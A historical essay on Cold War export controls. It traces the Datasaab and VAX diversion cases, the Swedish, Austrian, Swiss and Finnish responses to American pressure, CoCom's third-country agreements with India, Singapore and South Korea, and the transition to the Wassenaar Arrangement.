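But Stansaab needed an American license to deliver the system, and by the spring of 1977 the Commerce Department had still not granted one. Gunnar Hagtorn, a reporter for the Swedish business magazine *Veckans Affärer*, later used board minutes and dozens of interviews to reconstruct what the company did next. His article appeared in English in JPRS's *West Europe Report* (1981), a US government series of translated foreign press articles.

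The finished equipment sat in Stansaab's storerooms and tied up the company's cash. In July 1977 the chief executive, Gunnar Wedell, filed a narrower application without telling the board. It left out radar functions the Americans considered sensitive. The directors learned of the change on September 15, when the Saab-Scania representative asked him directly. The representative then entered a dissent in the minutes.

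The radar extractors were among the omitted parts. A transponder answers a radar signal with the aircraft's identity and height. Controllers can find an aircraft without one only from the echo of a primary radar, and the extractor turns that echo into data for the computer. Hagtorn concluded that the system would not work under Soviet conditions without extractors. Equipment that can track aircraft without a transponder signal is also useful for air defense, which is presumably why the Americans objected to it.

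At the September meeting Wedell proposed shipping everything without a license and calling the shipment a "loan" until a license arrived. The board neither adopted the idea nor flatly rejected it. Lennart Lübeck, a Ministry of Industry official who took part, warned of the diplomatic consequences, and another director thought the company should consult the government. The board then drafted a letter telling the minister of industry, Nils Åsling, that Stansaab could either break its contract with the Soviets or find some way around the license, and that both choices went beyond the board's responsibility. Nobody signed or sent the letter.

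In October 1977 the United States approved the narrower application on several conditions, including a Swedish guarantee to report what had been delivered. Shipments began late that autumn. Stansaab, which became part of a new company, Datasaab, in 1978, obtained the American components it had no license for, relabeled them and got them to Moscow with the help of Soviet diplomats. The Swedish side broke two assurances. The deliveries exceeded the license, and Washington never received the promised reports. Hagtorn blamed the government for the missing reports.

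Hagtorn was less successful in finding out who had approved the breach. Lübeck admitted it was "crystal clear" that the license did not cover the extractors, but insisted that the system could have worked without them. The chairman of the board could not remember what the directors had decided. Gunnar Söder, then under-secretary at the ministry, remembered discussing the license but not the outcome. Hagtorn suspected that the ministry had helped, directly or indirectly. He found strong evidence that the directors knew they were close to breaching the American terms, but the minutes contain no decision to do so.

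The smuggling came to light in October 1980. Ericsson, the telecommunications company, bought Datasaab a few months later and in April 1984 agreed to pay an American fine of $3.12 million. The fine was less than a tenth of the value of the Soviet contract, and Ericsson had not owned Datasaab when the equipment was shipped. Datasaab, then half state-owned, had broken the terms of an American license on a large scale, but apparently could not be charged with anything in Sweden. Åsling had pointed out that under Swedish law a board is responsible for what its company does. Hagtorn replied that this hardly mattered, since Datasaab had not violated Swedish law.

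### The VAX computers of 1983

The second case involved the VAX 11/780, a powerful minicomputer made by the American company Digital Equipment Corporation, and Swedish manufacturers had no part in it. In 1983 a consignment of VAX equipment went from the United States to South Africa and then north by sea toward the Soviet Union.

West German customs stopped part of the shipment in Hamburg on November 9. In *Letter to Gerhard Stoltenberg from Donald T. Regan* (1983), Regan thanked the West German finance minister on behalf of the US Treasury, which oversaw American customs. The case had reached the American press by November 21 (Burks, 1983, *Moscow-Bound Computer Is Seized*). Meanwhile, more crates had turned up in Helsingborg, a port in southern Sweden. *Computer probe* (1983), a report in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, said that Swedish police and customs officers had been watching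 four crates there since the previous weekend. It described the contents as among the most militarily sensitive computers in the world and reportedly capable of guiding nuclear missiles. Digital had apparently delivered the cargo to South Africa, and the South African and US authorities opened separate investigations.

Sweden did not send the crates on, but it took about a month to go from surveillance to a formal ban, which The New York Times' *Sweden Bars Computers On Way to Soviet* (1983) reported on December 22. The delay is consistent with the usual difficulty of finding legal grounds to hold goods in a neutral port. Customs officials in West Germany, a CoCom member, acted faster.

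The main penalty on record was the loss of the machines. According to Tech Monitor, the US Defense Department ended up with the computers seized in West Germany and traded them to the Air Force for an older IBM computer. The department used the IBM machine to track export licenses, in a center with a plaque dedicating it to the KGB, "which funded this project".

The two cases exposed different weaknesses. The United States could fine Datasaab, an established company with an American license, because its new owner wanted to keep doing business there. The people behind the VAX shipment had no business reputation to protect. They used Sweden only as a stop on the route, so a promise from Swedish industry would not have bound them.

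### New rules in Sweden, Austria and Switzerland

Sweden had already introduced a system for legitimate importers. From 1982 the Defense Materiel Administration (FMV in Swedish) handled imports of sensitive American computers and related technology. FMV inspected the buyer's premises before the US government licensed the sale, issued a certificate stating what the buyer would use the equipment for, and sent inspectors back every 12 months to check that the equipment was still there and being used as promised. Perle later told the Finns that US officials accepted Swedish applications only if FMV had approved them first.

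This went further than an import certificate, because someone checked the buyer's promise. It also suited a neutral government, because companies complied "voluntarily", in Perle's account, and a Swedish agency did the inspecting. But the checks began when a Swedish buyer wanted to import something. They probably could not have caught the VAX crates in Helsingborg, which were in transit from South Africa and had no Swedish user to inspect.

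When the National Academies delegation visited Stockholm in early 1986, it heard that attitudes toward export controls were changing quickly, largely because of publicity about diversion cases. The Swedes blamed "techno-bandits", people who set up companies in Sweden solely to re-export banned technology to the Warsaw Pact. The large manufacturers were generally not involved. The authorities had found it hard to stop the diverters, partly because Sweden had few laws that applied to them. The government had recently announced additional regulations to make Sweden a less convenient base.

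Swedish officials also had to consider Moscow, which kept criticizing them for "catering" to the United States. They responded in part by consulting closely with Austria and Switzerland, and they meant to keep Sweden's controls roughly similar to theirs. The three countries coordinated more closely than they had in the early 1950s, which made it harder for Moscow to single out Sweden or for Washington to play one neutral against another.

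In 1984 the Americans warned Austria more bluntly that without tighter re-export controls it would be left with "pastries and 1950s machinery". At the end of that year Austria adopted a law, which it called autonomous, that made the country of origin's restrictions on a shipment binding in Austria, including any re-export license requirement. A dealer in Vienna who sent an American computer on to Czechoslovakia without US permission now broke Austrian law as well as US law.

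This spared Austria from adopting the CoCom lists, since its officials could say they were respecting each supplier's wishes rather than joining an embargo. They told the delegation in Vienna that they did not share the American view on the need for export controls but respected the right of the United States to decide what its security required. But the Austrian law could be no stricter than the law it copied, so it did little about re-exports of West German or Japanese computers. A rule based on the country of origin also would not cover Austria's own products.

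Trade was the main reason for Austrian caution. Exports made up 35 percent of national output, and officials explained that Austria could remain neutral only if its economy was stable. They regarded trade as a right, whereas American law treated exporting as a privilege. Austria had recently signed a revised customs agreement with the United States and was putting it into effect, but the delegation concluded that the country still had significant problems with diversion and with goods in transit through its bonded zones. Neither Austria nor Sweden had a specific obligation to stop goods that had already left the country of origin.

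Some Austrian companies were looking for non-American suppliers because they could not be sure that the United States would approve re-exports.

Switzerland tightened its export rules in the same years and attracted less criticism than Austria. Europeans in the CoCom countries told the 1986 missions that all three neutrals had recently introduced "CoCom-like" policies and were now less of a problem than industrializing East Asian countries. Switzerland then became the first neutral to qualify for CoCom-style licensing under Section 5(k).

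The missions are better evidence of what governments had promised than of what the new rules achieved. The delegations visited each country only briefly, and most of what they heard came from officials and companies with an interest in looking cooperative. The Swedish journal Svensk Tidskrift gave a less favorable assessment. It reviewed Soviet technology collection in Sweden about three years after a 1984 book on the subject and found that the traffic was continuing much as before, though under harder conditions. Both accounts could be right, since the new controls made diversion riskier but did not remove the Soviet demand that drove it.

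### Finland: night sights, submersibles and an exchange of letters

Finland had the most to lose both from American pressure and from giving in to it. In 1981 it was the fifth-largest exporter of high technology to the Soviet Union, after West Germany, Japan, France and Italy. Its diplomats regarded any promise companies made to the Americans to respect US controls as the companies' own business, and tried to stay out of it. The embassy in Washington feared that the government might seem responsible if a company later broke the rules, so in the autumn of 1981 it got permission to stop helping Finnish companies with their American license applications.

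Perle ended this arrangement in March 1984. The Finnish armed forces wanted to buy American night sights for their anti-tank missiles, and he linked the sale to Finnish re-exports of high technology. Finland's ambassador complained that the Americans were holding the sights "hostage". Perle cited the Swedish FMV system as the model for Finland. The Finns refused to go that far, but they tightened customs rules on transit trade and added military electronics to their list of controlled arms exports. Åke Wihtol, a senior diplomat, told Perle in 1986 that Finland did not want to be "a loophole" for arms exports, or to look like one.

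The Americans did not think that much was leaking through Finland. US officials said repeatedly that there had been no substantial leaks of classified technology in the mid-1980s, according to minutes of their talks that Jensen-Eriksen read after the Finnish government declassified them. In 1979, however, the Finnish security police thought that "substantial amounts" of embargoed Western goods were reaching the Soviet Union through Finland. They were quietly expelling KGB officers and working with American and British intelligence.

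Finland could also control re-exports without admitting it was taking part in an embargo. Its trade with the Soviet Union ran on annual quotas agreed between the two governments. Every exporter needed a permit, and the Bank of Finland converted the rubles. Officials could therefore turn down a sale on the ground that the goods contained too little Finnish work.

Washington was worried about goods that Finland made itself. According to DefenceTalk, Perle confirmed that he had been particularly worried about digital telephone exchanges from Nokia, then a conglomerate and probably the leading Western supplier of telecommunications equipment to the Soviet Union. CoCom members had not agreed to restrict such exports until 1984, and Perle argued that they would not keep to the agreement if Nokia could sell freely. Nokia responded by limiting the American content of what it sold to Moscow and by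 conducting its own diplomacy. Its chief executive, Kari Kairamo, went hunting with a senior KGB officer and sailing with Perle. The strategy seems to have worked, since Nokia's Soviet sales grew rapidly in these years.

The most serious dispute concerned a product that needed no embargoed parts. In 1983 the Soviets asked Rauma-Repola, another Finnish conglomerate, to build two research submersibles that could dive to six kilometers. The company informed the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) at once and met its officers about a dozen times over the next three years. The CIA officers asked detailed questions but raised no objection. They seem to have doubted that the planned hull, cast from steel instead of titanium, would survive the pressure. Rauma-Repola signed the contract in May 1985 and told the US embassy within days.

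In February 1986, when it appeared the design might work after all, the Americans changed their minds. Their experts explained that the Soviets could use such vessels to cut undersea cables and remove the devices the US Navy used to listen for Soviet submarines. Perle admitted that the message about the project "never got to the right people", meaning the Pentagon. CIA officers told the company that other firms which had ignored their advice had gone bankrupt. The US ambassador, Rockwell Schnabel, then told President Mauno Koivisto that the United States had frozen all license applications for goods going to Finland until the matter was settled.

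Koivisto told Vice President George Bush that Finland would make sure nobody re-exported embargoed Western technology, but would neither break the contract nor forbid the sale of Finnish technology, because that would be hard to reconcile with neutrality and would offend Moscow. Finland usually drew this distinction, and the argument had worked in the 1950s for tankers and copper. But thirty years later Finnish industry depended on American components, and the freeze threatened companies that had nothing to do with submersibles.

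In return, the Americans offered Finland the licensing privileges of Section 5(k). Schnabel explained that the two governments would need to reach an understanding, and that an exchange of letters would be enough. The Finns had earlier turned down similar proposals from Denmark and West Germany, whose technology they could do without more easily than American technology.

In June 1987 Wihtol, Kairamo and the head of Rauma-Repola went to Washington to settle the details. The company could deliver the two submersibles after a delay and with reduced performance, but would accept no further Soviet orders. The wider arrangement consisted of agreed minutes and letters between Wihtol and a State Department official. Wihtol had noted beforehand that such an arrangement would not be legally binding but would have the "same significance" in practice.

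The difficult point was Finnish-made goods, which the government had always said it had no power to control. The letters limited the government's role to "information and consultations" and gave the sensitive work to the Confederation of Finnish Industries, whose chairman was Kairamo. The confederation screened export applications for CoCom-controlled technology and was to warn the US embassy as early as possible of any proposed sale. The government undertook to make the consultations effective. Finland had therefore conceded, through a business association, some of the control over its own products that it had refused the Americans in the 1950s. In return it received 5(k) status, becoming the second neutral, after Switzerland, to do so.

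This kind of arrangement was hard to enforce in court. In 1989 two Finnish businessmen were found guilty of treason for selling Western computer equipment to the Soviet Union. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 1991, ruling that breaking CoCom's rules was not treason because Finland had never committed itself to them. The men paid fines under ordinary Finnish export regulations.

### Did Sweden simply yield?

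Jensen-Eriksen writes that under American pressure the Swedes "had to give in as well", and a good deal of evidence supports him. Sweden's board for civil emergency preparedness believed an American embargo would send the country back to the age of the horse and carriage. Sweden introduced the FMV system soon after the Datasaab affair, and it gave the Americans much of what they wanted.

*Dealing with a High Technology Vulnerability Trap* (Mörth and Sundelius 1993) gives the Swedes more credit. It treats the American campaign as a security problem for a small industrial state that depended on a much stronger partner for its technology. In this account, the Social Democratic government and Swedish industrialists worked out a response together through informal channels, with little public debate, and used contacts across borders to mobilize support. The resulting policy was acceptable both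 to a neutral state and to Swedish voters.

The two accounts are partly about different questions. Sweden had little choice about whether to control American technology, and Mörth and Sundelius do not deny that the pressure was real, but it did have some choice about how. Swedish officials inspected Swedish factories, the companies' cooperation counted as voluntary, and the FMV checks applied to sensitive American computer technology rather than to everything on the CoCom lists. Companies also kept some freedom by looking for ways to design their products without American components. These terms seem to have been set by people who knew what Swedish companies could accept, which supports the argument about informal channels. The lack of debate is weaker evidence, because it may reflect consensus or a government that had given way and did not want to discuss it.

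The terms that Swedish officials and industry had shaped for themselves did not bring the best licensing treatment. Finland obtained 5(k) status in 1987 and Sweden did not, even though Sweden had accepted the FMV system two years before Perle recommended it to the Finns and had no long border with the Soviet Union to worry about. Sweden's record of diversion may have counted against it, or the Swedes may have been unwilling to give the assurances that Finland gave. They were annoyed to be behind the other two neutrals, and by November 1988 they had complained to Washington.

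## 1984–1991: agreements with India, Singapore and other third countries

The licensing privileges that Finland obtained and Sweden wanted were part of a wider campaign. In 1984 CoCom began its third-country initiative to persuade non-members to control exports much as its members did. By then its main concern had shifted from the European neutrals to South Korea, Taiwan and other fast-growing economies. These were starting to make chips and computers just advanced enough to be on CoCom's lists, sometimes in plants that Western companies had moved there. CoCom needed these countries to control exports of their own products as well as the Western goods that passed through their territory.

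*An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, part of a 1987 National Academies study, describes how a CoCom subcommittee reviewed the policies of some 20 non-members and grouped them by their attitude to CoCom and the quality of their controls. The subcommittee found that Australia and New Zealand shared CoCom's objectives. South Korea and South Africa shared them too but lacked adequate controls. Sweden, Switzerland, Austria and Ireland did not share the objectives but applied some controls, while Singapore, Malaysia and India did not share the objectives or apply controls to any extent. The subcommittee said it had too little information about Hong Kong, even though Hong Kong was British and Britain was a CoCom member.

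By early 1986 CoCom had targeted about 30 countries for agreements, and its members divided these countries among themselves. For each country, one member would negotiate a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of what the two governments would do. The other members would then base their own agreements on it. The United States took the lead with Singapore, South Korea and Malaysia.

### What a full memorandum asked for

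CoCom settled on five elements of an effective control program, which the National Academies listed in 1991:

- acceptable import certificates and delivery verifications
- control over re-exports of listed goods from CoCom countries
- control over exports of the country's own listed goods
- cooperation in checking buyers before a license and after shipment
- help with enforcement, including in free-trade zones and over transshipments

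Washington's objectives went a little further, as it also wanted third countries to monitor how the Soviet bloc used CoCom goods after an approved re-export. A country that accepted all these objectives would in effect have adopted the CoCom list for both its imports and its own products.

Like the neutrals in the 1950s, it would have had no say in that list. According to *Elements of a New Response*, a chapter of the National Academies' 1991 study, a cooperating country that wanted an exception for a sale to the Soviet bloc had to ask a member to submit the case. Having no say mattered little while a country only handled goods made elsewhere, but became more important as its own products improved.

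American officials assured the 1986 delegation to Asia that the proposed memorandum covered all CoCom-level technology, whatever its origin, but the delegation did not see the text. Origin mattered to American companies because a buyer could avoid a rule that covered only American computers by ordering a Japanese one.

### India's narrower terms

India signed early, seemingly on easier terms. India and the United States concluded a memorandum in November 1984 and finished the procedures for carrying it out in May 1985, according to a minister's answer in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of the Indian parliament (*Import of advanced technology from USA*, 1985). An earlier answer there, *Memorandum of Understanding on the Transfer of Technology between USA and India* (1985), shows that the memorandum was to cover everything on the US commodity control and munitions lists.

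The agreement covered a wide range of goods, but the Singapore *Business Times* reported in early 1986 that India had agreed to control only technology of US origin. If so, the agreement did not cover Japanese computers or India's own products.

India wanted access to American technology, which American companies were eager to sell there. One source told the 1986 delegation that license delays while Washington waited for India's signature had cost US exporters hundreds of millions of dollars, and that a Norwegian firm had meanwhile captured a large share of the Indian computer market. The estimate came from an interested party. If the claim about the Norwegian firm is true, a company from a CoCom member state was selling computers to India without waiting for a memorandum.

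India's main reward was the sale of an advanced American computer. In October 1987 the Indian and US governments signed one agreement on that computer and another setting guidelines for later computer exports, as the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reported. The signing came shortly before Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi's visit to Washington and helped relations that US arms sales to Pakistan had strained. India does not appear on the Commerce Department's 1990 list of countries with Section 5(k) benefits, which is unsurprising because controls on American goods alone were hardly comparable to CoCom's.

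### What Section 5(k) offered

Section 5(k) of the Export Administration Act originally only made the State Department responsible for negotiating with other countries about export controls. It was meant to carry out the policy in Section 3(9) of encouraging "other friendly countries" to restrict sales that could harm American security (*Principal Statutory Authority for the Export Administration Regulations*).

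Congress amended the law on July 12, 1985, to require the secretary of commerce to treat exports to a country outside CoCom in the same way as exports to CoCom members if negotiations with that country produced export restrictions "comparable in practice" to CoCom's. The amended text appears in the US Code's *National security controls* (2015).

The test suited the neutrals, who could qualify without joining CoCom or formally adopting its lists. The words "in practice" also meant that signing an agreement was not enough. Although the test formally offered equal treatment or nothing, US officials used the benefits as negotiating tools and promised them in stages, as a country put the five CoCom elements into effect.

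The Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of August 23, 1988 left the wording of 5(k) unchanged but gave countries with 5(k) agreements two benefits. Most re-exports to them or to CoCom members no longer needed US permission, although the Commerce Department could still require it for supercomputers, sensitive nuclear technology, eavesdropping devices and certain end users. American firms could also generally export to countries with 5(k) agreements, without a license, any goods that a CoCom member could sell to China merely by notifying the committee.

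But the same act removed the license requirement for exports of the least sensitive listed goods to any non-communist country, whether or not it cooperated. Easier access to such goods had been one of the basic rewards for cooperation. Congress was trying to help American exporters, but the change left U.S. negotiators with less to offer.

The 1988 act also created a certification separate from 5(k) status. The secretary of commerce had three months to determine which CoCom and 5(k) countries had an effective export control system. The criteria included deterrent penalties, enough technical expertise to judge license applications, trained investigators, documents that could trace a shipment, and exchanges of information about violations. Exports to a certified country would need no license. By the time of the 1991 study, the executive branch had not certified any country, including CoCom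 members, although several non-members had received 5(k) benefits for years.

### Which countries received which benefits

The table shows when the Commerce Department announced each benefit, using the dates that the National Academies published.

| Benefit | Switzerland | Finland | Austria | Sweden | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General license for less sensitive listed goods (G-Com) | Aug 1987 | Aug 1987 | Dec 1987 | Jul 1987 | Oct 1987 |
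| General license for sales to government agencies | Aug 1987 | Nov 1988 | Dec 1987 | Jul 1987 | Oct 1987 |
| General license for sales to state-controlled bodies | Aug 1987 | Nov 1988 | – | Jul 1987 | – |
| License decision in 15 days, or 30 with an extension | Aug 1987 | Aug 1987 | Mar 1988 | – | – |
| Re-export of lower-level goods to China without US approval | Aug 1987 | Nov 1988 | Dec 1987 | – | – |
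| Distribution license covering more advanced goods | Jun 1986 | Nov 1988 | – | – | – |
| General license for goods that required only notice to CoCom | Jul 1989 | Jul 1989 | – | – | – |
| Re-export to CoCom countries without US approval | Jul 1989 | Jul 1989 | – | – | – |

A ninth benefit, a general license for trade among CoCom members, was still in draft in December 1990, and no country outside CoCom was eligible for it. Austria expected to receive the remaining benefits in the Swiss and Finnish package by the end of the year.

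Sweden was only partly excluded from 5(k). It received three benefits in July 1987, a month before Finland received any, but it lacked faster licensing, the better distribution license and the freedom to re-export. By November 1988, the Swedes had complained to Washington. That month, Finland gained four more benefits and Sweden gained none.

Sweden and Singapore also had the least valuable benefits. The National Academies panel thought only the better distribution license, the re-export exceptions and the last two general licenses had significant value. G-Com had become almost redundant after the 1988 act, because nearly everything it covered could now be exported to any non-communist country without an application.

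Switzerland, Finland and Austria had only informal arrangements with the United States, but it treated them better than Singapore, which had signed a memorandum, probably because the three neutrals had working controls. In 1989 the Swiss government processed 20,000 license requests, fewer than 2,000 of them for trade with the Soviet Union or Eastern Europe. When Swiss exporters re-exported foreign goods or sold products with foreign parts, the government gave copies of the licenses, known as "Swiss blues", to any government that asked, most often the United States.

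### Singapore: objections, then a signature

Singapore depended on trade more than any of the neutrals. Its exports were worth three times its gross domestic product, and about 400 ships a month passed through its harbor, roughly a tenth of them from the Soviet bloc. In early 1986 the government controlled no exports except munitions and explosives, and its import certificate system was largely nominal. The United States had few people working on the problem. Its customs attaché responsible for Singapore worked in Bangkok and also covered Thailand and Malaysia.

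The United States was pressing Singapore to sign a memorandum, and Singapore was resisting. While a National Academies delegation was visiting, the *Business Times* published an article listing objections to the American draft, and the delegation did not think the timing was a coincidence.

According to the article, the United States had offered no easier licensing in return for a signature and was treating Singapore's license applications as if the country were a significant diverter. Singapore's government lacked the staff and legal authority to monitor transshipments. The draft covered products that Singapore was only beginning to make and that buyers could get elsewhere without controls, so Singapore would lose business to its competitors. It was also broader than what Washington had accepted from India. The article also criticized the United States as increasingly protectionist about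 textiles, tariff preferences and intellectual property, yet unwilling to trade concessions on one issue for concessions on another.

The complaint about incentives is puzzling, because Section 5(k) had provided for CoCom-style treatment since the previous July. Perhaps American negotiators had not made a specific offer, or Singapore doubted that it would qualify. The objection about staff was stronger, because Singapore would have started with almost nothing. Hong Kong had 14 full-time investigators and 300 officers who did spot checks part-time, and its officials still described their ability to monitor the harbor as limited.

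Singapore signed a memorandum with the United States in 1987. On October 21 the Commerce Department announced general licenses for less sensitive goods and for sales to government agencies. Further benefits depended on how Singapore carried out the agreement, and it had received none by December 1990.

It is uncertain whether Singapore accepted the broad American draft or negotiated terms closer to India's. The State Department refused to show the agreements to the National Academies panel, which had to rely on comments from American and foreign officials. From these comments, the panel inferred that the agreements in general did not systematically cover re-exports from CoCom countries or third countries' own listed products. It also concluded that Asian third countries other than Hong Kong had taken "very few concrete steps" toward export control programs. The panel's 1990 mission did not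 go to Singapore, so these findings are weaker evidence about Singapore than those from the 1986 visit.

The panel thought that Asian governments saw cooperation as a way to raise their international standing and to placate the United States on one trade issue while fighting it on others. That would fit Singapore, where the *Business Times* had listed export controls among trade disputes. A government with this motive has good reason to sign an agreement but much less reason to hire inspectors.

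### Malaysia, South Korea and Hong Kong

In 1986 Malaysia was the world's largest assembler of semiconductors, but it had no security-based export controls, even on chips or the machines that make them. It did restrict trade with Israel and South Africa. The chip plants belonged to American, Japanese and a few European companies, which imported materials into nine free-trade zones and shipped out assembled components.

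Multinational companies directly controlled the movement of all CoCom-level technology in Malaysia, so enforcement was not yet an issue for the Malaysian government. This worked only as long as the technology stayed inside foreign-owned plants, but the government hoped that local firms would learn from the multinationals and had founded an institute to design specialized chips. The United States wanted a memorandum from Malaysia too, but Malaysia had not received 5(k) benefits by 1990.

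South Korea had stronger security reasons to cooperate, although they concerned North Korea more than the Soviet Union. It did not trade directly with the countries CoCom embargoed because it assumed goods sent there could end up in the North. In 1986 it controlled exports of military equipment and accepted American limits on re-exporting arms, but it had no formal controls on dual-use goods. A Korean source told the delegation that sellers had more bargaining power in the arms market, while buyers had more in dual-use technology. Korea could not easily replace American weapons, but it could buy lasers from West Germany, as one Korean company did after repeated delays in American licensing.

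South Korea signed a memorandum in 1987, and its parliament ratified it in 1989. But when a National Academies delegation visited Seoul in February 1990, it found that talks on a 5(k) agreement were less advanced than it had heard. Trade officials described Korean products as "low tech" and therefore not subject to controls. The delegation was not sure they had seriously considered how an agreement would affect Korean exports. The Commerce Department was planning to grant South Korea two benefits late that year, faster licensing and the general license for sales to government agencies.

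Hong Kong had the most developed controls of the places the delegations visited outside Japan, and it did not need a memorandum. Its system was an extension of Britain's, and its control list was a published version of CoCom's. In 1988 it issued 290,000 export licenses, and from 1985 through 1989 its enforcement unit brought 103 prosecutions, two of which led to prison sentences. Many of the cases involved computers going to Macao, which had no export controls even though it was administered by Portugal, a CoCom member. Hong Kong is also absent from the 5(k) table, but the Commerce Department required import certificates for controlled goods going there, as it did for India (National Academies).

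### Designing out American parts

In 1986 companies elsewhere in Europe told the National Academies delegations that, like Swedish and Austrian companies, they were looking for ways to avoid American parts and the re-export controls that came with them. One British firm was using a computer to list its American parts so it could look for substitutes, and another had teamed up with two European companies to end its dependence on US sources. A company in Singapore bought an American machine tool but fitted it with Japanese electronics, because the Japanese had promised spare parts without delay. There was also some evidence that Soviet buyers were turning down non-American equipment with important American parts because they feared spares would not arrive.

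If this was common, the United States could have lost leverage over the long term, because the delegations also heard that firms were hard to win back once they had changed suppliers.

It is much harder to say how common this was. The evidence is mostly short, anonymous comments from companies that disliked the rules and were speaking to a panel that could recommend changing them. Many said they were looking for other suppliers, but few gave an example of a part they had replaced. Companies also mentioned other reasons for looking, including the risk of future embargoes, paperwork and the strong dollar, and none could say how much each had mattered.

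One West German company reported that its European operations had submitted 625 re-export requests in 1985. Decisions took three to four weeks on average, and sometimes ten. The US government returned 53 requests without action, usually because it wanted more information. Such delays are a nuisance for a company promising delivery dates, but probably not enough on their own to justify redesigning a complicated product.

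The evidence from Asia is weaker still. A 1985 survey by the American Business Council in Singapore found no sign that its members had lost business because of controls, although they were increasingly worried about missed opportunities. In 1990 the delegation found that Korean firms seemed to be replacing American components with Korean ones for commercial and nationalistic reasons, but it found no evidence that they were doing so to avoid the rules. American business representatives in Japan could not name a product that a Japanese company had developed mainly to escape US controls, with the possible exception of some civilian nuclear technology.

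Design-out probably occurred in some European firms and was rare, or at least not visible, in East Asia. The National Academies missions did not measure American content before and after the rules tightened, so they cannot show how much trade design-out affected.

### Why the results were limited

In 1987 the National Academies panel found that none of the agreements so far came close to meeting American objectives. The agreements with the European neutrals covered selected goods from CoCom countries and in most cases left out the neutrals' own products. The 1991 panel was only slightly more positive. It credited the third-country initiative with "limited success" but complained that few CoCom members had pursued agreements and that the cooperating countries enforced them unevenly.

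CoCom's other members had little enthusiasm for the project. Some disliked asking third countries for re-export controls because they considered such controls extraterritorial when the United States imposed them. In 1990 Japan was issuing about 30,000 export licenses a year for South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore, some 40 percent of its total. It said it would rather not have 5(k)-style agreements with them. Belgian officials found it hard to justify imposing controls on third countries when many other members obviously did not. US officials largely overlooked this, partly because they doubted that their partners would insist on all five elements.

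Most CoCom members rarely restricted sales of listed goods to non-communist countries, except for munitions and items that could help spread weapons of mass destruction. A third country therefore gained nothing from CoCom as a whole by cooperating and risked little by refusing.

The United States threatened to restrict some high-technology exports to countries that did not cooperate. The National Academies panel called the threat "hollow", based on Commerce Department licensing figures, some of which appear below.

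| Country | Applications approved, 1987 | Applications approved, 1989 | Rejected, 1987 | Rejected, 1989 | Average processing time, 1989 (business days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 2,470 | 1,637 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Finland | 831 | 565 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Austria | 891 | 531 | 5 | 4 | 13 |
| Singapore | 1,560 | 1,294 | 26 | 3 | 10 |
| South Korea | 3,177 | 4,017 | 5 | 0 | 11 |
| Taiwan | 4,855 | 4,960 | 5 | 12 | 17 |

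Taiwan had no agreement, no formal export control system and no licensing benefits. In 1989 the United States nevertheless rejected only about one in 400 applications to export there, roughly the same share as for Singapore and a smaller one than for Austria. The licenses it approved for Taiwan that year were worth $12.1 billion. On this evidence, a country that refused to cooperate lost little access to American technology.

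But the panel may have underestimated the benefits. Approvals for Taiwan took almost twice as long as those for Switzerland and Finland. Rejection rates also don't reflect the main advantage of a general license, which is that exporters don't have to apply. Between 1987 and 1989, approved applications fell by about a third for Switzerland and Finland, 40 percent for Austria and 17 percent for Singapore, while they rose slightly for Taiwan and by a quarter for South Korea. Faster growth in Taiwanese and Korean trade explains some of the difference, but the pattern is what one would expect if the benefits were saving exporters paperwork.

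Singapore's complaint about being treated as a diverter also seems to have had some basis. In 1987 Singapore had by far the highest rejection rate of the six, about 1.6 percent. By 1989, after it had signed the memorandum, the rate had dropped to 0.2 percent. The numbers are small, and the value of the rejected goods fell much less, from $15.2 million to $10.2 million, so the memorandum may not have caused the drop.

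The threat had been credible for Finland, where a freeze on license applications in 1986 quickly brought the government to negotiate. It was weaker against Taiwan, partly because much more trade was at stake. In 1987 the United States approved licenses worth $373 million for Finland and $6.4 billion for Taiwan, about 17 times as much. A similar freeze on Taiwan would have hurt many more American companies, and Taiwan could have turned to Japanese suppliers. Finland also had to worry about being seen as part of the Soviet sphere, which made American disapproval more damaging.

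The European neutrals cooperated partly because they felt some threat from the East, but most Asian governments did not think their security depended on the superpower military balance. Outside Europe, the United States therefore had to rely more on commercial incentives, which the panel expected to lose their appeal as third countries began to export more advanced products. The panel recommended shortening the control list and no longer requiring fully cooperating countries to get US permission for re-exports. It also recommended giving those countries a role in reviewing the lists and individual cases, as observers or members.

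South Korean officials had already told the 1990 delegation that they were interested in joining CoCom instead of only having a memorandum with the United States. As a member, South Korea could have pressed the whole group to embargo North Korea and argued for removing controls on goods it wanted to sell. Membership would also have meant recognition as an advanced country.

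## 1990–2021: from the end of CoCom to export laws in transit hubs

South Korea became interested in joining CoCom just as the committee was losing its purpose. Communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe in 1989, and their successors wanted Western technology. CoCom offered them easier access in return for controls of their own, much as it had done with third countries. Tech Monitor reported that CoCom relaxed its rules at a meeting in Paris and gave Hungary, Poland and Czechoslovakia the best terms, but required them to set up controls against re-export.

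On May 1, 1992, CoCom took Hungary off its list of proscribed destinations, the first country it had removed. According to a statement in the White House's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1992), American officials had worked closely with Hungary on safeguards for the use and transfer of controlled technology.

In June 1992 a high-level CoCom meeting made the offer more general by creating a cooperation forum for countries undergoing major reform. These countries would build export controls, and CoCom would relax its restrictions on them. Members had settled little else, judging by NonPro Archive's *Page 156 from FCO 177-654*, a summary of a British Foreign Office paper. Britain wanted to begin with modest procedural changes, go further as a country's controls proved effective and it made progress on democracy and arms control, and finally remove the country from the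 list. The American position was similar or slightly more cautious.

The United States wanted to keep China and Vietnam out because neither was undergoing major reform. The argument for inviting them was that participation might encourage them to build effective controls. One possible compromise was to invite them once they met the conditions, but this would have excluded them when encouragement might have mattered most.

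CoCom could offer the former communist countries more than it ever could Singapore or South Korea, which could already buy most Western technology. Hungary, for example, gained access to goods that CoCom had been denying it.

### Wassenaar brings in the neutrals

In November 1993 the 17 members agreed to close CoCom, which ceased to exist on March 31, 1994. They kept applying its lists nationally while they negotiated a successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement. According to the Arrangement's official history, Austria, Finland, Ireland, New Zealand, Sweden and Switzerland, all former "cooperating countries", took part from 1994. Russia, Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia followed in September 1995, and South Korea, Argentina and Romania in April 1996. Bulgaria and Ukraine brought the number of founding members to 33 that July.

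Membership no longer conflicted much with neutrality, because the new group included Russia and was not one bloc's embargo against another. The neutrals also gained a say in the control lists, after more than forty years without one.

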